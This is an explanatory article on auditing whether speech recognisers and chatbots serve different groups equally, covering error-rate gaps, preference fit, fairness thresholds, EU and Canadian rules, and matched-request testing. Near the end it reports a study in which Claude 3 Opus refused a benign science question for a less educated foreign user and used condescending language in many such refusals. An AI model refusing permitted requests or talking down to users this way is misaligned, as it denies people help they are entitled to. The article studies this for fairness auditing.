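# Whether an AI system serves different people equally well, and how to check it

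## What it means for an AI system to fit different people

Chatbots and voice assistants serve people who differ in language, accent, sight, education, culture and values. Developers usually judge such a system by its average result on a large set of test requests, which can be high even when the system serves some of these people poorly. Researchers in speech technology, machine learning and the social sciences have developed methods for finding out who is served poorly, by how much, and why. Two kinds of failure are common and easy to confuse.

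A voice assistant might set a fifteen-minute timer when someone asks for fifty minutes. Such mistakes happen much more often to some speakers than to others. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of accented English. In each set they compared a standard accent, either Mainstream US or Standard Southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish English) to 26 (Vietnamese English, in readings from *The Little Prince*). It shrank reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it grew again with the latest releases.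 Because they chose the worst-served accent in each set, these gaps are larger than most speakers with a minority accent would experience.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) covers newer models that take in audio directly. Two of them, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed all six accents in the test about equally well, with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. But a speech synthesiser produced the voices, and synthetic speech is probably easier to transcribe than a real person talking in a kitchen.

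The other failure concerns style. On the website Arena, people type a question, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses 128,317 of these votes, all on English-language conversations from 2024 and 2025, to estimate how much tastes vary. A user with average tastes prefers an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users would rather not have the table. About 46% dislike emoji, and 9% want shorter answers although the average user wants longer ones. In a simulation where users with this spread of tastes were each given one of ten chatbots, the best chatbot for the average user was not the best for 53% of them. These shares come from a statistical model that treats every vote as independent, so some of the disagreement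 may come from the same person's preferences changing between votes.

OpenAI met the same problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users had grown used to, with GPT-5. MacRumors (2025) reported complaints that the new model lacked the old one's personality and that its replies were too short. A day after the launch, OpenAI said that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. That November its head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that with more than 800 million users "we're well past the point of one-size-fits-all". The company added style settings such as "Friendly", "Efficient" and "Candid", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the default changed again in May 2026, with more personalisation and fewer gratuitous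 emoji. If ChatGPT's users have similar preferences to Arena's, slightly under half of them welcomed having fewer emoji.

### Quality gaps and preference fit

Auditors use the term "subgroup" for a set of users who share one or more traits, such as language, age or disability. When subgroups agree on what success is but a system succeeds more often for one than for another, the difference is a quality gap. For example, speakers of Vietnamese English and speakers of Mainstream US English both want a transcript to match what they said, so a system that transcribes one group more accurately has a quality gap.

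Preference fit is how closely a system's answers match what particular people want, in matters where people reasonably want different things. These include tone, length and the use of tables, as well as many questions of value. For questions of value, researchers distinguish between covering the range of views people hold, following one stated perspective faithfully, and presenting views in proportion to how common they are.

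The two faults need different tests because they have different standards of success. To find a quality gap, a tester runs the same task for each subgroup and counts errors against an answer key, which for speech is a careful human transcript. The ideal result is the same low error rate for everyone. Preference fit has no answer key, so the tester has to ask people what they want, or watch what they choose, and compare the system's answer to each person with what that person wanted. A good result may be different answers for different people. A chatbot that gave every user the same reply would pass a simple check for equal treatment but could still suit half of them badly.

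Using one test in place of the other leads to wrong conclusions. Someone who read the Arena votes as a measure of quality would conclude that tables make answers better, and would then impose them on the 42% who don't want them. The opposite mistake is to measure only whether users are pleased. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people were asked to find an embassy on a city map. Some used a friendly chatbot, some used a chatbot that gave the same directions tersely, and a control group clicked through written instructions. People liked talking to the friendly chatbot more than the terse one, and they also found the embassy more often with it. But the control group, which had no chatbot, found it most often. A satisfaction survey comparing the two chatbots would have missed that. The researchers also found no significant evidence of a difference between men and women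 in how much the style mattered, which is a reason to be careful about guessing people's preferences from their gender.

The line between the two is not perfectly clear. Accuracy swayed Arena votes more than any other feature of an answer, as one would expect of a shared standard, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users gave it no weight. Part of this variation may come from mistakes by the language model they used to score accuracy. Even if it doesn't, a person who votes for a wrong answer because it reads nicely still has a wrong answer, so it makes sense to treat accuracy as part of quality however people vote.

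### How a language model is made, and where a mismatch can enter

To build a language model, developers gather an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and filter out what they judge to be poor. They then train the model to predict the next piece of text, adjusting its internal numbers a little after each prediction. By the end of this stage, called pretraining, the model has learned grammar, facts and ways of speaking roughly in proportion to how often they occurred in the text.

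A model may work less well in a language or dialect that has little text in its training data, such as African American English. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites a 2025 count by Deas and colleagues that puts the dialect at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open pretraining collections. Common quality filters also remove it more often than mainstream American English, which shrinks its share further.

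A model fresh from pretraining continues text but is bad at following requests. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. Human raters then compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. These raters can introduce both kinds of mismatch. If they mostly share one culture or one taste in formatting, their choices will favour it. If none of them reads a language well, they won't catch the model's errors in that language.

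There are far too few raters to judge every answer the model produces in training, so developers build a stand-in for them. This is the reward model, a second model that learns from the ratings to predict which answer people prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual design the scores translate into a predicted vote like this:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that raters should split evenly, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% of them should prefer A. The formula doesn't account for who is rating, so the score represents raters in general. When developers combine the ratings of people who disagree (pooling), a minority's taste can therefore only reduce the majority's lead.

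In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers now supplement this with programs that check answers in mathematics and code, and with language models that grade answers in place of people. Where grading still depends on taste, the taste reflected in the scores becomes the default style for every user. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, found that common instruction-tuning methods already narrow a model's range. On questions with many valid answers, the tuned models tended to repeat a few of them, and they were worse than pretrained models at adopting a particular person's judgments. But the pretrained models were harder to use because they followed instructions poorly,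 so a developer can't get a better fit just by leaving out the later training.

A voice assistant also needs a speech recogniser, which learns from recordings and can add a second quality gap depending on whose voices they include. Mojarad and Tang tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", had higher error rates, while a dropped final consonant ("tes'" for "test") mostly affected only that word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer mistakes overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

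### What an average leaves out

Developers could catch all this in testing, but they often miss it because of how they add up the results. In an invented example, a developer tests a voice assistant on 10,000 requests spoken in three accents, before and after an update.

| Speakers | Requests | Correct before update | Correct after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent A | 9,000 | 8,640 (96%) | 8,820 (98%) |
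| Accent B | 800 | 720 (90%) | 720 (90%) |
| Accent C | 200 | 100 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,460 (94.6%) | 9,600 (96.0%) |

The update raised the assistant's failure rate for speakers with accent C from 50% to 70%. These speakers make up only 2% of the test, so their results barely affect the total, and a developer who looks only at the bottom row sees a good assistant getting better.

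Real test sets can be just as lopsided. Metzger and colleagues cite VoxPopuli, a multilingual collection with 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, of which 29 hours are English in 15 European accents. If a recogniser's error rate on those 29 hours rose from 10% to 20%, its average over the whole collection, weighted by hours, would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. They also counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the developers' technical reports for the systems they studied. Only 12 used a set built with any attention to accent diversity.

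Disaggregated evaluation fixes the reporting problem by reporting a system's results for each subgroup as well as for everyone together. In the invented table, the subgroup results are the three rows above the last one. They show which subgroups get worse results, but not why. Speakers of accent C might, for instance, have sent harder requests or used worse microphones.

Two older studies made this way of reporting well known, though their numbers describe products of their time. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face in a photograph as male or female. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned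 women. Splitting the results by skin type alone would have understated the problem, because Face++'s program got 16.5% of darker-skinned people wrong overall, but 0.7% of the men and 34.5% of the women. Photo quality differed between countries, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where photo quality was more even, and darker-skinned women again had by far the highest error rates.

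*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the landmark study for speech, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using clips matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong counts as useless, 23% of the Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, against 1.6% of the white speakers'. To check whether word choice explained the gap, the study compared 206 short phrases that speakers from both groups had said in identical words. The error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, which points to pronunciation and rhythm, and so to the recordings the systems had learned from. Region may account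 for some of the gap, a limitation noted in the paper, because the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States. But errors also rose with the number of African American English features in a clip.

### The order of an audit

An audit differs from a table of percentages mainly because the auditor matches the clips, checks another explanation for a gap and acknowledges one that remains possible. Before seeing any results, the auditor chooses the subgroups, decides what counts as success and whose judgment defines it, and settles how large a gap would matter. Setting that threshold afterwards would make it tempting to place it just above the gaps found. The auditor then tests quality and preference fit separately, and asks whether chance or a difference in the requests could have produced any gaps. Tracing causes in the training text, the recordings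 and the ratings is slow and expensive, so it should wait until a gap has survived those checks. The cause then suggests a remedy, such as more recordings, different raters or answers adapted to each user. After applying it, the auditor repeats the original tests for every subgroup, since a change that helps one group can make things worse for another.

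## Choosing the groups, the outcomes and the size of gap that counts

Suppose a bank asks an auditor whether its voice assistant serves all its customers well. The same assistant can pass or fail depending on which customers the auditor compares, what the auditor measures and how large a gap counts as unacceptable.

### Which groups to compare

The obvious groups to compare are the ones that discrimination law protects, such as sex, race, age, religion and disability. A gap between them may be unlawful, and other auditors use the same categories, which makes results comparable. But legal categories are often only indirectly related to the cause of a failure. A speech recogniser works from sounds and has no direct information about race. In the 2020 study of five American recognisers, errors rose with the number of African American English features in a clip. Language, dialect and accent are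 closer to the cause, so grouping customers by them gives the bank a better idea of what to fix. The boundaries between these groups are unclear, though, because many people speak several languages or change their accent depending on who is listening.

To group customers by ability, an auditor asks what they can see, hear, say and do with their hands. A blind customer and a deaf customer are both disabled in law, but a voice assistant may be a great help to one and useless to the other, and an average over all disabled customers would hide that. Even narrow groups may be too broad. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a national standard, uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average. Collecting data in proportion to their numbers doesn't solve this,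 because someone with a rare combination of impairments is still rare in the data. The auditor should read individual cases where the system failed these customers, as well as computing rates.

An auditor can also let an algorithm sort customers into clusters with similar errors or similar tastes, without using any labels. This can turn up groups nobody thought of, such as people who call from their cars. But the clusters may change with the algorithm's settings, and customers can't tell which one they belong to. Some clusters will also look badly served just by chance, so the auditor has to confirm each one on new data.

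The choice of groups also determines the reference population, the people whose judgments or results define success. If this population is too broad, overall results can hide errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, gives a hypothetical example in which two groups of equal size answer a question. Option A is chosen by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, but still gets the overall result of 50% right. Dividing people further, by age and then by gender and religion, can reveal more such errors, but each group then has fewer respondents, so its result is less certain.

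A group's average is a poor guide to any one member. Suppose 60% of customers over 65 want short answers, compared with 40% of younger customers, which would be a large difference in an audit. An assistant that gave short answers to everyone over 65 and long answers to everyone else would still be wrong for 40% of its customers. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend using demographic labels to define and audit a reference population, but not to assume what its members think.

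Collecting labels can also endanger the people they describe. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) want companies to collect more labels because they help to locate failures, but warn that noncitizens and queer people may not be safe disclosing who they are. They suggest collecting as few attributes as possible and keeping them separate from other data. The bank could avoid labelling its customers by paying volunteers to test the assistant and describe themselves, although volunteers may be more confident with technology than its other customers.

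### Which outcome to measure

Accuracy is the usual outcome to measure, but it can hide refusals if it counts only the requests the assistant answers. Suppose two groups of customers make 100 legitimate requests each. The assistant refuses 2 of group A's requests and answers 93 of the other 98 correctly. It refuses 20 of group B's and answers 76 of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy on the requests it answers is about 95% for both groups, but group B gets 17 fewer correct answers. The auditor should divide the number of correct answers by all legitimate requests. A refusal should count as a success when it is the right response, such as when a caller asks for someone else's balance.

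The effort people need to complete a task matters too, because small failures add up. Paying a bill by voice might take five commands. If each command works 95% of the time for one group and 80% for another, and failures are independent, 77% of the first group's payments go through without repeating a command, but only 33% of the second group's. An auditor who checked only whether customers eventually succeeded might find no gap. Accessibility Standards Canada requires alternatives to AI decisions to match them in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience, and an auditor could reasonably use the same four criteria to compare effort.

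Tone is partly a matter of quality and partly of fit with people's preferences. Nobody wants an assistant to talk down to them, but customers differ on how chatty it should be. Members of the group concerned are the best judges of whether a reply is condescending, because outsiders may not notice.

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to collect, but the embassy experiment showed that it is the least reliable on its own. It also depends on expectations. A customer used to being misheard may be pleased with an assistant that understands four out of five commands.

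The seriousness of a failure depends on its consequences. A wrong word in a shopping list is a nuisance, but Raman and colleagues point out that one in a court transcript can become part of the official record and affect a judgment. The bank's main outcome should probably be whether the customer completed the task, but it should also report refusals, effort, tone and satisfaction.

### Equal results, a minimum, or the worst-served first

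The auditor could require equal results for every group, a minimum result for every group, or the best achievable result for the worst-served group. Suppose the bank can pay for 100 hours of new recordings to train its speech recogniser. Accent groups A and B are the same size, and the assistant succeeds on 70% of requests from each. Each hour spent on group A raises that group's success rate by 0.25 percentage points, while each hour spent on group B raises that group's rate by 0.2 points.

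| How the bank spends the hours | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| 50 on A, 50 on B | 82.5% | 80% | 81.3% |
| About 44 on A, 56 on B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| No recordings | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A bank that wants the highest average spends all its hours on group A. If every group must reach 80%, the bank does best by splitting the hours equally. A bank that puts the worst-served group first chooses the third row. That row also satisfies a rule that requires only equal results, but so does the last row, in which the bank does nothing. A bank that had already reached 95% for group A could even satisfy this rule by making the assistant worse for that group until its success rate fell to 70%.

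The levelling-down objection in philosophy is that equality can come from harming some people while helping nobody. The objection is weaker when people compete for something. If the assistant hands out a limited number of appointments, better service for group A leaves fewer for group B, so slowing A down could help B. But when the assistant reads out a balance, one customer's good result takes nothing from anyone else, so making the service worse for some customers would help nobody.

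A minimum answers the objection better, but not fully, because a bank could let group A fall from 95% to 80% and still meet an 80% minimum. Someone also has to choose the number, and gaps above it don't count. Putting the worst-served group first never rewards a bank for harming the others, but it can require a large sacrifice for a tiny gain. If nothing can raise group B above 70%, the rule on its own also treats 95% and 71% for group A as equally good. The usual fix is to do the best for the next-worst group once the worst-served can gain no more, and so on upwards.

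There are also compromises. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford to ask people about only some comparisons between answers, and who lets a language model guess their preferences in the rest. They give each person i a score U_i for how accurately the resulting training data represents that person's preferences. The developer then chooses whom to ask so as to maximise

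J = Σ w_i (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ

where w_i is the importance given to person i, ε is a positive constant and ρ is a number no greater than 1 (for ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power). With equal weights and ρ = 1, this maximises the average. Lower values of ρ give more credit for helping people whose scores are low. In the main experiments, one setting was ρ = −5 with ε = 0.5, which makes a small gain for someone at 0.70 worth about three times the same gain for someone at 0.95. If ρ is negative enough, the formula picks the allocation with the highest minimum, provided there is only one such allocation.

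Ding and colleagues proved that maximising the average can leave a group below its minimum even when the budget could have met every group's minimum, as in the first row of the table, and that suitable weights can always fix this. In training experiments that favoured a chosen group and people who were poorly represented, using real labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on real labels alone. But those experiments used profiles with synthetic preferences, so we don't yet know how much real users would benefit.

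For the bank's assistant, I would require every group to reach a minimum and forbid any update that makes a group's results worse. The second rule prevents levelling down. The auditor should still publish the remaining gap, since a bank could meet both rules and then improve results only for customers who already do well.

### The four-fifths rule

Some auditors borrow a threshold from the 1978 American employment guidelines. Under the four-fifths rule, a hiring process is suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. To apply the rule to a voice assistant, an auditor divides the lower success rate by the higher one. If the success rates are 95% and 80%, the ratio is 80/95 = 0.84, so the assistant passes, even though it fails four times as often for the second group (20% of the time, compared with 5%).

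The problem gets worse as systems improve, because the rule compares success rates without accounting for how rare failures have become for the better-served group.

| Success rate of the better-served group | Lowest rate that passes for the other group | Failures in the other group, relative to the better-served group |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79.2% | 20.8 times as many |
| 95% | 76% | 4.8 times as many |
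| 50% | 40% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 8% | 1.02 times as many |

Comparing groups by the ratio of their selection rates makes sense in hiring, where most applicants are often rejected, but the same comparison is far too lenient for a voice assistant, which should succeed nearly every time.

Whether a system passes also depends on the choice of outcome. If success in the 2020 study is measured as the share of words without an error, the ratio of Black to white speakers' results is 0.65/0.81 = 0.80, which just passes. If it is measured as the share of clips with a usable transcript, the ratio for the same recordings and recognisers is 0.770/0.984 = 0.78, which fails.

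Comparing failure rates, by contrast, can make a small gap look large. If a system succeeds on 95% of one group's requests and 80% of another's, the second group's failure rate is four times as high. The same is true of 99.9% and 99.6%, but there the gap is only three extra failures per thousand requests, rather than 15 per hundred. A gap of three per thousand might be acceptable for setting timers and unacceptable for emergency calls, while 15 per hundred is hard to defend in a bank. An auditor should report both success rates and set the threshold as a number of extra failures, based on how much each failure harms the user.

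### Which preferences deserve matching

Preference fit is more awkward to judge than quality, because a system can give people exactly what they ask for and still do harm.

The easiest case is harm to others. According to the law firm Cooley, EU law has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, even if some users want them. Harmful views are harder. A chatbot designed to present opinions in proportion to how common they are will also present prejudices in that proportion. If it is designed instead to cover the range of reasonable views, someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

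Preferences can also be uninformed. A customer who likes short answers may not know that they leave out a fee. Poor options can also shape what people want, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Someone whom voice assistants have misheard for years may say they would rather type. If the bank accepts that answer without asking why, it will see no demand for better speech recognition among the customers who need it most.

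Such preferences may still be worth matching, because people usually know their own lives better than a developer does, and a developer who overrules them may only be imposing a different taste. That customer may prefer typing for other reasons, such as privacy on a train. Accessibility Standards Canada leans this way, saying that people should help determine their own needs. It also says that an organisation should use AI sign-language interpretation only if the person agrees to it and can switch to a human at any time.

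Some products, however, have a purpose that justifies favouring certain preferences. Ding and colleagues give the example of a teaching assistant for guided practice, whose developer might give extra weight to students who prefer guiding questions to brief answers. That seems fair for a tool students use to practise, but it would be overbearing in a general chatbot that someone has opened to look up a date.

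I think auditors should exclude preferences that harm other people and test the doubtful ones rather than decide for themselves which count. For example, they can tell the customer about the missing fee and ask again, or give people working speech recognition for a few weeks and then ask whether they still prefer typing. If people keep the preference, the assistant should match it. Auditors can still influence the answers by choosing which facts to mention, so the report should include people's answers from before and after the test.

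### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of audit, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the amended law, requires the data used to train, validate and test these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Developers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. The European Commission's *Article 13* adds that a system's instructions must state its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Neither article sets a limit on the gap in performance between groups. The rules would probably cover a bank assistant that judged loan applications, but not one that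 only read out balances.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

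The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made audits easier to run. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health, which can stop a company from checking whether its system works equally well for everyone. The amendment extended an exception, previously limited to developers of high-risk systems, to companies that build or use other AI, if the data is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias and the company follows strict safeguards. The extension does not require companies to look for bias, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

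The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive, covers many consumer services provided after 28 June 2025, including banking, online shopping and e-books. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt. The directive mostly requires companies to offer alternative ways to use a product or service. For instance, a covered product that uses speech must offer an alternative to speaking. A bank's information must also be no harder than upper-intermediate (B2) language. A bank could probably comply by letting customers type, even if its voice assistant misheard most people who stammer, so the directive guarantees access but doesn't close a gap in quality.

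*EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the AI Act will also require high-risk systems to follow EU accessibility law where that law covers them. Ireland's National Disability Authority expects a new version of EN 301 549, the technical standard that companies test against, to take legal effect on 16 December 2026. Until then, the 2021 version applies.

Canada's standard, CAN-ASC-6.2, is more demanding but voluntary. An organisation that follows it must tune its AI systems to perform comparably for people with disabilities in accuracy, reliability and robustness, and must report results for them separately. It must also offer an equivalent alternative to AI decisions, because proportional representation in the data won't help everyone. The standard distinguishes equality, giving everyone the same treatment, from equity, fitting resources to each person's needs so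 that everyone can reach equal outcomes. It sets no numerical threshold for "comparably" because, according to its introduction, precise specifications would suit neither the diversity of people with disabilities nor the pace of change in AI.

### Disclosure instead of fixed outcomes

Raman and colleagues defend not prescribing a numerical threshold, such as 80%, for general-purpose models. They argue that what counts as fair depends on the use, and a company that releases a model for any purpose can't know all its uses. Removing bias from the model itself can also make it less useful. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

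They propose duties to gather and share information instead. Companies that supply models should study how their training decisions affect different groups, and disclose which businesses use the models and for what. If employers and landlords all rely on the same model, one flaw could disadvantage the same person repeatedly, and nobody could trace it without knowing who the model's customers are. Businesses that build products on the models should disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the product personalises its answers, and what people use it for. They should also test the product before and after release, and so should outsiders. To protect users, companies could give demographic data only to auditors and public agencies.

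A company could publish a fourfold gap in failures and keep selling the product. Raman and colleagues concede that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, although they cite cases in which publicity led companies to change or withdraw a system. Their argument is also much stronger for the supplier of a model than for the bank. The bank knows who its customers are, what they are trying to do and how a failed payment affects them, so it has the context to set a pass mark. Raman and colleagues allow for this by accepting that laws for a particular field might set specific limits on gaps in performance.

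## Sending the same request as different users

If one group of the bank's customers gets fewer correct answers than another, the two groups may have asked different questions. In a matched-request test, the auditor rules this out by sending the same request several times and changing only a cue about who is asking. A consistent difference between the answers must then come from the cue. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2004 experiment that used this method on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan submitted invented applications for thousands of jobs, and those with names like Emily or Greg got callbacks at a 50% higher rate than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

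### Setting up the test

The auditor needs requests whose right answer doesn't depend on the cue. "How do I block a stolen card?" works, but "What number do I call for an ambulance?" doesn't if the cue is the user's country. Exam questions are easy to score because they come with an answer key, but they aren't typical of what people ask. Requests from real chat logs are more typical but rarely have a key. The auditor can replay only the first message of a logged conversation, because a different reply might have led the person to write something else next.

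An auditor can signal who the user is through a name, a short biography or a way of writing. Names are realistic, since some chatbots store them. In 2024 ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, according to Eloundou and colleagues. But names signal some traits, such as gender, more reliably than others, and they reveal nothing about most disabilities. A biography can state any trait, but it can easily read like a caricature. Writing style, dialect and accent often reveal who real users are, but it is hard to change them without also changing the request a little.

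Everything else about the request should stay the same. If a professor's biography mentions the violin and a mechanic's mentions fishing, the auditor can't tell whether the chatbot responded to the education or to the hobby. Using many versions of each cue also helps, because with only one name per group, a difference might come from that name rather than from the gender it suggests.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same user can get different answers to the same question. The auditor should send each version of the request several times and compare user A's answers with each other as well as with user B's. If A's answers disagree with each other on 80 questions in 1,000, then 90 disagreements between A and B are not unusual. The auditor should judge the system by whether the disagreements between A and B mostly favour one user.

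Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which user got which answer. Eloundou and colleagues had a language model look for harmful stereotypes in pairs of answers. At first they told it which group each answer had gone to, and it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, often doing so again when they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups from the model reduced the problem.

### Counting the pairs

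Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 questions as user A and then again as user B.

| | Correct for B | Wrong for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for A | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong for A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

The chatbot got 80% right for A and 77% right for B, a gap of 3.0 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 90 questions on which the results differ. If the chatbot answers b questions correctly only for A and c questions correctly only for B, out of n questions in all, then

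gap = (b − c) / n

95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here the margin is 1.96 × √89.1 / 1,000, or 1.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the cue made no difference, each of the 90 questions would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would turn up about twice in a thousand tests.

Someone who saw only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from two separate sets of questions. The margin would then be

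1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 1,000)

or about 3.6 points, which is larger than the gap, and the auditor might dismiss a real difference as noise. Pairing helps because some questions are much harder than others, and both users asked the same hard ones.

The benefit of pairing shrinks when the chatbot's answers to the same question vary from run to run. If it answered 130 questions correctly only for A and 100 only for B, the gap would still be 3.0 points, but the paired margin of error would also be 3.0. Repeated runs help. For each question, the auditor subtracts B's share of correct runs from A's, then averages the differences over all the questions. The sample is still only 1,000 questions, so treating five runs of each as 5,000 separate questions would understate the margin.

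### Short biographies

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. Those models are several generations old, so the numbers are out of date, but the experiment still shows what can go wrong for users and in a test.

The questions came from two public sets: the 817 in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country. One described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. In another, Alexei, from a small Russian village, wrote in broken English about fishing and repairing old cars. As a control, the researchers also sent each question with no biography. Refusals count as wrong answers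 in the accuracy figures.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. But Alexei's biography differs from the neuroscientist's in almost everything, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran another experiment, changing only education and country and keeping the hobbies and other details identical. The table shows the share of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

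| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy dropped much more when the user was both less educated and Iranian than when only one of these was true. It was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated American, and the same for the educated Iranian as for the educated American. For the less educated Iranian, it was 25 points lower than for the educated Iranian. An auditor who reported education and country separately would have averaged this result with much better ones. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison, although its SciQ accuracy fell to between 93.1% and 94.1%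 with another set of less educated biographies.

Llama's results show why a version with no biography makes a poor baseline. Compared with that baseline, Llama scored 23 points lower on science questions with the less educated Iranian's biography, but it also scored 21 points lower with the educated American's. Most of the drop may therefore come not from prejudice but from a small model doing worse when irrelevant text precedes a science question. On TruthfulQA, all four biographies instead raised Llama's accuracy. It is safer to compare two biographies of similar length and style.

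Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users more often, 10.9% of the time across both sets of questions, compared with 3.6% with no biography and 3.0% to 3.8% for the other kinds of user. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of the time for everyone. One SciQ question was what type of bomb releases a much larger fraction of its energy as heat than conventional bombs. With no biography, Claude correctly answered nuclear bombs. When the biography described a less educated Russian, Claude declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

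Some of these answers may instead have come from the model treating the user's biography as a character to play. When asked how to invest and beat inflation, Claude replied as Alexei, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The biography came just before the question, with no explanation of what it was for. This is still a failure, but it might not happen in a product that labels such information as a user profile. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by putting information about the user where the product normally keeps it. Eloundou and colleagues told ChatGPT the user's name through either its memory feature or the custom instructions that users can write, and the resulting measures of gender bias were almost perfectly correlated (0.97).

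### Less fluent English

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested newer models and changed the writing instead of adding a biography. They built a dataset called FABLE from requests that real users had typed in Chinese, all for writing tasks such as drafting a message, summarising an argument or editing a text. A language model translated each request into English several times, with instructions to write at a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of five dimensions. These come from a rubric for marking learners' essays:

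- content, meaning how relevant and developed the ideas are
- organisation
- vocabulary
- language use, which is mostly grammar
- mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation

This produced 190,911 versions. The researchers then gave the same sample of 5,000 to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The answers tended to copy weak content, organisation and vocabulary from the requests, but not spelling and grammar mistakes. So someone who asks for a letter in badly organised English will tend to get one that is spelled correctly but is less well organised than the one a fluent writer would get. This is a particular problem for people who use a chatbot because they find it hard to organise a letter in English.

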